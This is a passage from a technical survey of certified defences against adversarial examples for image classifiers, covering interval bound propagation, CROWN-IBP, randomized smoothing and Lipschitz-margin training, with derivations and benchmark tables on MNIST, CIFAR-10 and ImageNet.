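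The simplest shape is a box, which gives the same bounds as IBP. Another is a zonotope, which writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, all between −1 and 1. In the small network, the two inputs are the unknowns e₁ and e₂. After the ReLUs, the units are

h₁ = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃
h₂ = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄

where e₃ and e₄ are new unknowns that cover the error of replacing each ReLU with a line. The e₂ terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper end beats the box's 4, but the lower end is worse than the box's 0.

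DiffAI could handle much larger networks than the semidefinite method. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended it to DenseNet-100 and ResNet-34, which has 34 layers, whereas the first provably robust networks had at most two convolutional layers. DiffAI's original accuracy figures are hard to compare with those of other methods because its developers scaled the images differently and their values of ε don't match. After checking with the developers, Gowal and colleagues reported that their own results were significantly better than DiffAI's.

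### Training with intervals alone

Gowal and colleagues used only interval bounds. For each image, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a range for every class's score. They took the bottom of the range for the correct class and the top for every other class, then computed the cross-entropy loss on these worst-case scores.

Bounding the scores separately gives looser bounds than necessary. Suppose the scores for "7" and "1" include the terms 3h and 2h, where h is a hidden unit between 0 and 1. Bounding these terms separately gives a worst-case difference of 0 − 2 = −2, although the actual difference, 3h − 2h = h, is never negative. Gowal and colleagues therefore combine the subtraction with the last layer's weights before applying the intervals. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, this step and the choice of cross-entropy together raised the median certified accuracy of their smallest network from 69.9%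 to 75.1%, and of their largest from 81.7% to 83.7%.

The full training loss is

κ · L(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

Training begins with κ = 1, so the network first learns the task from clean images. Then κ falls gradually to ½ or 0 while ε rises from zero to its target. On MNIST, the first phase lasted 2,000 steps and the transition 10,000, out of 60,000. Training on CIFAR-10 took 3,200 passes through the training images.

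Training failed without the gradual rise in ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. This is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the networks had probably learned to predict 1 for every image. A constant output is perfectly robust, and its interval has zero width.

Each IBP training step was fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with PGD training and 2 minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train larger networks and try many more settings.

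### Better starts and shorter schedules

The intervals are widest at the beginning of training, before the network has adapted. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, used a tighter bound for this stage. Their method, CROWN-IBP, finds the ranges of the hidden units with fast intervals and then runs CROWN's linear bounds backwards once, from the margin to the pixels. It trains on a blend of the two bounds:

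(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound)

Both are valid lower bounds on the margin, so any weighted average of them is valid too. On the small network, β = ½ gives −1, halfway between −1.5 and −0.5. In the usual schedule, β falls as ε rises, so training ends with interval bounds alone. The backward pass takes time proportional to the number of classes, which is only ten for these datasets.

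These are the certified accuracies that Zhang and colleagues compared, from quick bounds and not an exact solver.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.45% | 92.98% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 84.99% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 33.06% |

Part of the gain at 2/255 comes from the verifier, since an exact solver raised the IBP figure to 50.02%. At 8/255, however, the table understates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that the IBP result there needed an extra loss on PGD images, and that intervals alone gave 26.48%.

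Training was still slow. One later version of CROWN-IBP took 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, 900 of them for the gradual rise in ε. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced this to the random weights at the start. If each unit in a layer has n inputs, the average interval width grows from one layer to the next by a factor of about

(n/2) · (average size of a weight)

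Xavier initialisation, the usual choice, makes this factor ¼√n. One layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs per unit, so that layer alone made the intervals about 45 times wider. They instead drew the starting weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1.

They also found that IBP training switches off too many units. A ReLU that is off for every picture in the ball outputs zero, so its interval has no width and the bound improves. But a unit that is always off can't help tell pictures apart, and it passes no gradient back. Shorter schedules made the problem worse.

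To counter this, Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation to every layer, which recentres the sums so that fewer units stay off. While ε was increasing, they also penalised widening intervals and an imbalance between on and off units. They reached 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes, slightly above CROWN-IBP's figure. Training took 20 to 60 times less computation in total than earlier methods on the same type of network.

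### Clean and certified accuracy

The next table lists clean and certified accuracy for the earlier methods. The "faster dual bound" is a 2018 version of Wong and Kolter's method that estimates some terms with random projections. Gowal and colleagues trained its MNIST network themselves but took its CIFAR-10 figures from the original publication.

| Dataset and ε | Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
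|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Semidefinite bound | 95.8% | 65% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Dual bound | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Faster dual bound | 86.48% | 73.08% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Faster dual bound | 68.28% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Faster dual bound | 28.67% | 21.78% |
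| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 49.49% | 32.04% |

The networks differ in size, and the IBP results benefit from an exact solver that was allowed ten minutes per image. But IBP's advantage at larger ε is too big to come from the solver alone, which added only half a percentage point to what the intervals had proved on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tighter dual bound certified more images than IBP only at 2/255.

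### Why the loosest bound trained best

These results were surprising because interval bounds are much looser than the other bounds on ordinary networks. Part of the explanation is that they become tighter on networks trained with them. On the IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, interval bounds certified 91.79% of the digits and the exact solver certified 91.95%.

The small network shows how training can achieve this. Suppose x₂ is multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the units compute ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) and ReLU(x₁ − wx₂). The true maximum of y is 2 for every such w, but the interval bound is 2 + 2w. Training on the bound therefore pushes w towards zero, where the bound is exact. Once w is below 0.25, the bound is tight enough to prove the network robust. But the network has then lost most of its ability to use x₂, which matters if x₂ carries information about the class.

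Interval bounds are the loosest on most networks, but after such training they can certify more inputs than methods that are normally tighter. On a small IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues certified 89.32% of the digits with intervals, 34.74% with CROWN, and 2.23% with Wong and Kolter's bound.

This doesn't explain why networks don't adapt even better to tighter bounds. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the linear bounds restrict the weights too much. They trained a small MNIST network with the faster dual bound while raising ε to 0.3. The weights in its second layer did not grow, and they began to shrink at around ε = 0.2, when the verified error also started to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. This evidence comes from only one small network.

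*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) instead examines how the bound responds to small changes in the weights. Gradient descent works best when a small step in the weights changes the loss by a small, predictable amount, and the paper studies two ways this can fail.

- **Discontinuity.** CROWN chooses the lower line for each unstable ReLU according to the unit's range. If the range is −1 to 1.01, it uses the line z, which goes down to −1. If the range shifts slightly, to −1.01 to 1, it uses zero. The lower bound on that unit jumps from −1 to 0, and the gradient gives no warning of the jump.
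- **Sensitivity.** The zonotope bound, called DeepZ, has no such jumps, but small changes in the weights can change it a great deal. The slope of each line depends on the unit's range, which depends on all the earlier weights. In the paper's MNIST experiments, DeepZ became highly sensitive very early in training.

Interval bounds change continuously with the weights and involve no such slopes. On this account, tighter bounds help only if gradient descent can make use of the tightness. This fits the results better than the idea that loose bounds are better in themselves, and it also explains why DeepZ can train badly even though its bounds are tight and continuous.

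On this account, averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights should help, because it turns a jump in the loss into a slope that gradient descent can follow. When later work smoothed the loss this way, networks trained well with tighter bounds, which supports the idea that the difficulty lies in the optimisation. But averaging over many copies of a network adds computation, and speed was one of the main reasons to use intervals.

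### The price of interval training

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' normally trained network classified 83.34% of clean images correctly. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowered this accuracy by about 13 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and 34 points at ε = 8/255, where the network misclassified more than half of the clean images. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only about one point, even at ε = 0.4.

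At 8/255, the IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between 32.04%, the share of images the exact solver certified, and 34.77%, the share the network still classified correctly under PGD. The 2017 adversarially trained network has no certified lower bound, so it could in principle be less robust than the IBP network. Its record under attack makes this unlikely, and its clean accuracy is far higher, so it would be the better choice for most uses.

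Certified training lost more accuracy on larger images. Gowal and colleagues trained an IBP network on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with changes of at most one grey level. It classified 15.96% of clean images correctly, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training, and certified 6.13%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so the certified accuracy was well above chance, but the classifier was too inaccurate for practical use.

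Some of the loss comes from how intervals restrict a network. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP networks were extremely sparse, with most weights near zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, and that larger networks are often preferable. Larger networks also start training with wider intervals, so they need a more careful schedule.

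Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that enlarging a network cannot make interval analysis exact for every problem. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with real images, so it can't explain a 34-point loss on CIFAR-10.

Even so, Kaulen and colleagues report in 2026 that the best methods for this kind of training are still based on intervals, which they use to bound the worst-case loss. They also report that the resulting networks still do far worse on clean images than ordinary networks do.

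## Guarantees from added Gaussian noise by randomized smoothing, 2018–2026

Randomized smoothing, unlike interval training, works with any network and needs only its outputs. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain Euclidean length can alter the result.

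The guarantee covers the whole voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, but not the base classifier, the network whose predictions are counted as votes. The base classifier may still have adversarial examples very close to the picture.

### From privacy to robustness

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed the idea from differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise to the statistics computed from a database. With the noise, changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. The paper treats a picture as the database and its pixels as the records, so noise can hide a small change to the pixels in the same way.

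A randomized program A has this property if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

P(A(x) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) in S) + δ

In this formula ε and δ measure how well the noise hides a change, not the size of an attack. Two pictures count as neighbours if an attack of the chosen size can turn one into the other. When A gives each class a score between 0 and 1, the average scores obey the same inequality. If the winning class has an average score s and the next has s′, the label cannot change as long as

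s > e^(2ε) · s′ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

With e^ε = 1.5 and δ = 0.01, an attack can lower the winning label's average score from 0.80 to about 0.53 at worst and raise the other label's from 0.15 to 0.235 at most, so the predicted label does not change. Lecuyer and colleagues applied their method, PixelDP, to Google's Inception network on ImageNet. They knew of no earlier defence with guarantees that could handle networks and datasets of this size.

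*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained larger radii from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance L apart have a divergence of αL²/(2σ²), where α is any chosen number above 1. Running a network on the noisy pictures cannot increase this divergence. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest divergence that could change the winner of the vote and solved for L to get the radius.

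They also trained the network to give similar answers on clean and noisy copies of a picture. They acknowledged that earlier attempts to stop attacks by training with noise had failed. Unlike those attempts, their method also added noise at test time, and the proof depends on that noise.

### The smoothing theorem

Both guarantees were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes can justify. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the highest probability of any other label. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label after every change shorter than

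R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size or design.

The other labels share what is left of the vote, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Writing p for p_A and using Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) gives the formula that most papers use:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies.

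1. An attacker moves the picture by some change δ, and all the noisy copies move with it. The label survives if the base classifier is still right on more than half of them.
2. The votes reveal that errors make up 10% of the original noisy copies, but not where those errors lie. The proof therefore looks for the most harmful arrangement.
3. Moving the picture makes some noisy copies more likely and others less. The copies that gain the most lie furthest in the direction of δ, so the worst arrangement puts all the errors there, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, proves that no other arrangement is worse.
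4. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture, here 0.64. After a move of length ‖δ‖ towards it, the share of correct votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

A change of length 0.3, for example, leaves at least 75% of the votes correct.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for ordinary networks, but only as an estimate, because they assumed that the errors fill a half-space. For the smoothed classifier, the half-space is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee whatever shape the errors have.

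Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius R is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same votes on the original picture but a different winner on the altered one, so no proof from the same votes can give a larger radius. With two classes and p = 0.9, R is 1.28σ, while the formula of Li and colleagues gives about 1.03σ and the privacy argument gives much less than either.

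The simplified formula certifies a smaller radius than the full one when several labels share the remaining votes. If the top label gets 45% and no other label gets more than 10%, the simplified formula certifies nothing, because p is below one half, while the full formula certifies a radius of 0.58σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends the full formula especially for strong noise, which tends to spread the votes over many labels.

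### Certifying one picture

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Choose the class. The program labels 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. Draw the samples. It labels 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. Bound p from below. From this count, it computes a value that the true p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
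4. Compute the radius or abstain. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it returns no label.

The second batch has to be new, because a label that won the first one may have been lucky there.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 votes agree. If the true probability were p, a unanimous vote would have probability p to the power 100,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound of p = 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the radius is about 1.9. If 1,000 of the votes had gone to other labels, the bound would be about 0.989 and the radius 1.15.

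Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each. The added noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, nearly 15 times the certified radius of 1.9.

With 100,000 samples, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.8σ, so no picture can get a larger one, even if the base classifier gives every possible input the same label. Ten times as many samples raise this cap only to about 4.35σ. Raising σ is a more effective way to increase the radius, but it makes the picture harder to recognise.

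Too much noise can also make a class disappear from the smoothed classifier's predictions. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noisy copies with σ = 0.5 are about 28 away from the original picture. If a class filled only a ball of radius 20, it would lose the vote even at its own centre. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses such examples, where the certified radius first grows with σ and then falls to zero.

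Sampling is slow. In 2019 each certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a certificate takes far fewer noisy copies, and 100 of them took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. With only 100 copies, however, the program abstained on 12% of the pictures, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force it to abstain with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius, because the theorem guarantees which label wins the vote but still allows a near tie.

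*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) tries to avoid the sampling by training a network to predict the radius. The network overestimated the radius for 19% to 23% of the test pictures, by about 30% on average. Because a predicted radius may be too high, it gives no guarantee, and the guarantee is the main advantage of randomized smoothing.

The certificates rely on random sampling, so someone who certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with an error probability of 0.001 per picture should expect up to ten incorrect certificates, without knowing which ones. Lowering the error probability to one in a million only shortens the radius certified by a unanimous vote from 1.91 to 1.82.

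### The ImageNet results of 2019

Ordinary training rarely includes pictures this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy pictures, as Lecuyer and colleagues had. Cohen's group used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and certified 500 full-resolution ImageNet test pictures.

| Euclidean radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
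| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

The published table gives σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0, but that must be a mistake, because even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 certifies only 1.9. In a later comparison in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), this kind of training certified 19.4% at radius 2.0 with σ = 1.0 and nothing with σ = 0.5.

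The percentages come from only 500 pictures, so their standard error is about two points. They were still a big advance, because no other method with guarantees had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

The table also shows the main trade-off. Weak noise leaves the pictures readable but can't certify large radii, and strong noise does the reverse.

### Training for the vote

Noise training asks the base classifier to be right on noisy copies of the original picture. An attacker will move the picture first, so Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained on noisy copies of attacked pictures. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. It looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

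−log( average over noise of F(x′ + noise)_y )

where F(·)_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class y.

Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses instead, taking the logarithm before averaging, and found the attack ineffective. An attacker who follows this average can keep making one misclassified copy worse without changing the outcome of the vote. Suppose the classifier assigns the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 on three noisy copies. The correct class wins the vote by two to one, and the average probability is 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. The average of the three separate losses is 2.37, nearly all of it from the third copy.

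SmoothAdv estimates the average from at most eight noisy copies during training and uses the same copies to update the weights. Salman and colleagues certified the finished classifier with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the attack worked.

| CIFAR-10, Euclidean radius | Noise training (Cohen) | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
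| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

The last column combines pre-training with unlabelled pictures. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5.

Part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 probably comes from training on more noisy copies of each picture. When Sun and colleagues used four copies of each picture at every step of ordinary noise training, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25 was 50.0%, up from the 43% in the table. SmoothAdv reached 57.0% with the same σ, so it kept about half of its advantage.

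*MACER* (2020) trains without adversarial attacks and adds a loss term that directly rewards a larger certified radius. It is much faster than SmoothAdv as a result, but training still took 62 hours on CIFAR-10 and 118 on ImageNet. According to *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), such training can increase the average certified radius by 10% to 20% but requires more than ten times as much computation.

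### What the average radius rewards

The average certified radius became the usual score for comparing these methods. It is the mean of the radii over the test pictures, counting zero for any picture the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Sun and colleagues examined ten leading-conference papers that adapted their models and claimed the best results to date. Seven based the claim on the average radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

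They object that the radius rises extremely steeply when p is close to 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7 to a picture's radius, the same amount as raising p from 0 to 0.76. Training can therefore raise the average radius by perfecting results on easy pictures while neglecting hard ones.

As an extreme example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the pictures in a test set with two equally common classes, but its votes on the other half are unanimous. Sun and colleagues compared it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every picture, again with σ = 1.

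| Samples per picture | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the useless classifier always has the larger average radius. Its average has no upper limit, because the radius certified by a unanimous vote keeps growing with the number of samples.

The same preference appears in real networks. These figures are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and include a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the score. The method drops the hard pictures partway through training, shows the network the easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them.

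| Training | Average radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| Easy pictures only | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

On CIFAR-10, training that deliberately neglects hard images gave the highest average certified radius of all the methods tested, at each of three noise levels. MACER's average radius is over 40% higher than that of training with Gaussian noise, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 12 percentage points lower.

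MACER and SmoothAdv still certify about three times as many pictures as noise training at radius 2.0, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress. But the average radius hides which inputs do worse. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a high average radius but never learns certain faces. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p over the test pictures.

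### Denoising before classifying

The methods above all train a classifier specifically for noisy images. Denoised smoothing (Salman et al., 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier combined.

Diffusion models suit this job because they are already trained to remove Gaussian noise. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues combined such a model with an off-the-shelf classifier, denoising each noisy copy in a single step. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev evaluated the combination on ImageNet without retraining either part. The other rows in this table come from the 2024 study of average radii.

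| ImageNet method | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.5 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 53.6% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

At σ = 0.5, denoising beats SmoothAdv by 21 points on clean images and by 15 at radius 0.5. Part of this gain comes from the classifier used with the denoiser, which has 305 million parameters, while the other methods used the much smaller ResNet-50. The denoising results also used 10,000 samples per image instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest radius that can be certified from 3.8σ to 3.2σ, or 1.6 at this noise level. This may be why the advantage disappears by radius 1.5.

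The zeros at radius 2.0 also come from the cap, so they don't show that an attack of that length would succeed. With a million samples, a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of about 2.2.

The comparison is less one-sided on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, diffusion denoising and SmoothAdv both reached 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but denoising had higher accuracy on clean images, 86.6% against 73.4%. At radius 0.75, SmoothAdv reached 47.5% certified accuracy and denoising 35.3%. Denoising therefore looks like the better choice for small radii, especially since it doesn't require training a new network.

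### Noise that depends on the picture

Some pictures remain recognisable under strong noise and others don't, so no single σ suits them all. But choosing σ separately for each picture can invalidate the certificate, because an attacker's change to the picture might also change the σ chosen. The votes would then come from a different distribution, to which the original certificate does not apply.

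Dual smoothing handles this by also certifying the choice of σ. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and has its own certified radius, within which the choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ. Sun and colleagues proved that the label cannot change within the smaller of the two radii. They set each certificate's error probability to half the usual 0.001 because the two add up.

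On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing reached 45.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method that also varied σ. The paper reports this gain of about 6 percentage points as a relative improvement of 15.6%. Certifying one image took 22.6 seconds, 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

However, a fixed σ does better over a wide range of radii. On ImageNet, dual smoothing reached certified accuracies of 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, even after fine-tuning its classifier. Plain denoising with σ = 0.5 did better at all three, and with σ = 1.0 it did better at radius 2.0 (24.0% against 17.0%). Dual smoothing offers some protection at every radius with one system, but choosing σ for a particular radius works better when that radius is known in advance.

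*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise from pixel to pixel, since the border of a picture, for example, can often take more noise than the centre. If pixel i has noise σᵢ, the certificate covers every change δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/σᵢ has Euclidean length below Φ⁻¹(p). These changes form an ellipsoid. For two pixels with noise 0.25 and 1.0, and p = 0.9, the ellipsoid extends 0.32 from its centre along the first axis and 1.28 along the second. The largest ball inside it has radius 0.32, which is set by the pixel with the least noise.

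Hong and colleagues used a small network to design the noise for each picture. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, they report 65% certified accuracy, compared with 23% for the best earlier method, a relative improvement that their abstract gives as 182.6%.

These figures deserve a lot of caution. The small network computes the noise from the clean picture, and the proof assumes the noise stays the same when an attacker alters that picture. Hong and colleagues argue that fixing the noise makes the certificate sound, but a classifier in use receives only the altered picture and would compute its noise from that.

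The gap is more serious because the noise may also have a non-zero mean. Suppose the small network predicts the label of the clean picture and adds a pattern that encodes its prediction. The main classifier could detect the pattern through almost any amount of noise, so the votes would be nearly unanimous and the certified radius would be very large. Yet an attacker who fooled the small network would change the answer. Nothing in the paper shows that its networks do this, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Dual smoothing includes a second certificate to close this kind of gap.

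Two simpler versions avoid the problem by using the same noise pattern for every image, but their gains in certified radius were much smaller. A learned pattern improved results modestly, and a hand-designed one made results on CIFAR-10 worse.

### Small changes to every pixel

Euclidean certificates are poorly suited to attacks that change every pixel slightly. In a picture with d values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its center, so a certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d. The tightness theorem of Cohen and colleagues implies that smoothing with Gaussian noise can't certify a larger ℓ∞ ball from the votes alone, because that ball's corners would lie outside the certified region.

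The radius has to be at least 1.74 for ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and about 6.1 for ε = 4/255 on full-size ImageNet images. Even if all 100,000 samples voted for the same class, certifying a radius of 6.1 would require σ = 1.6, and clean accuracy in the 2019 experiments had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.0.

Changing the type of noise doesn't stop the certified ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as the input dimension d grows. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a broad class of distributions with independent noise at each pixel, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Hong and colleagues list a distribution whose noise is not independent across pixels and whose density depends only on the largest pixel change. Its ℓ∞ radius is λ · ln(1/(2(1 − p))), which depends on d through the noise scale λ, because keeping the standard deviation of the noise at each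 pixel at 1 requires λ to be about √3/d. On CIFAR-10, a unanimous vote then certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.005, compared with 0.069 for Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation.

These results are less discouraging if larger pictures can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues argue. Suppose someone enlarges a 56 × 56 picture to 224 × 224. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels divides the noise by four, so the larger picture can take four times the σ and remain as readable as the smaller one. The Euclidean radius and √d both grow fourfold, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks only if the extra pixels carry new detail that the stronger noise would destroy, so the theorems don't show that every increase in resolution makes smoothing worse.

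Whether smoothing or interval methods certify more images depends on ε and the image size. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of 0.43 from its centre. SmoothAdv certified 58% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 54% for CROWN-IBP at this ε. For ε = 8/255, none of the methods that Sun and colleagues compared in 2024 certified more than about 23% at a radius of 1.75, while Shi and colleagues certified 35% with intervals. On ImageNet, a change of one grey level puts the corners at 1.52. SmoothAdv certified 37% of full-size images at 1.5, while interval training certified 6% of reduced-size images.

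## Guarantees from a limited Lipschitz constant, 2018–2026

A third way to prove robustness, besides interval bounds and randomized smoothing, is to build the network so that a given change in the image can change its scores by only a limited amount. The margin of one ordinary prediction then gives the certified radius.

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If L = 1 and two pictures are a Euclidean distance of 0.1 apart, their lists of scores are at most 0.1 apart.

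### From margin to radius

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the formula that most later work uses. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to a picture.

1. The list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖ in Euclidean length.
2. Let a be the fall in the correct score and b the rise in some wrong one. Then a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖².
3. The lead over that wrong class shrinks by a + b. This sum is largest when a and b are equal, which makes it √2 · L‖δ‖.
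4. The label can't change while this is smaller than the margin, so

radius = margin / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. The usual test radius for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires a margin of only 0.2. A radius of 0.14 allows only small changes, such as altering one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each.

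A large margin does not show that a network is robust unless L is known, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

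### Why the usual estimate of L is too high

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers use an upper bound. They find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiply these factors together. For a linear layer, the factor is the largest singular value (spectral norm) of its weight matrix. For a ReLU, it is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can exceed the network's true constant because different layers may stretch different directions the most. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

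Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product was about 40 times too large for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. Their median certified radius was 0.012, equivalent to changing one pixel by three grey levels.

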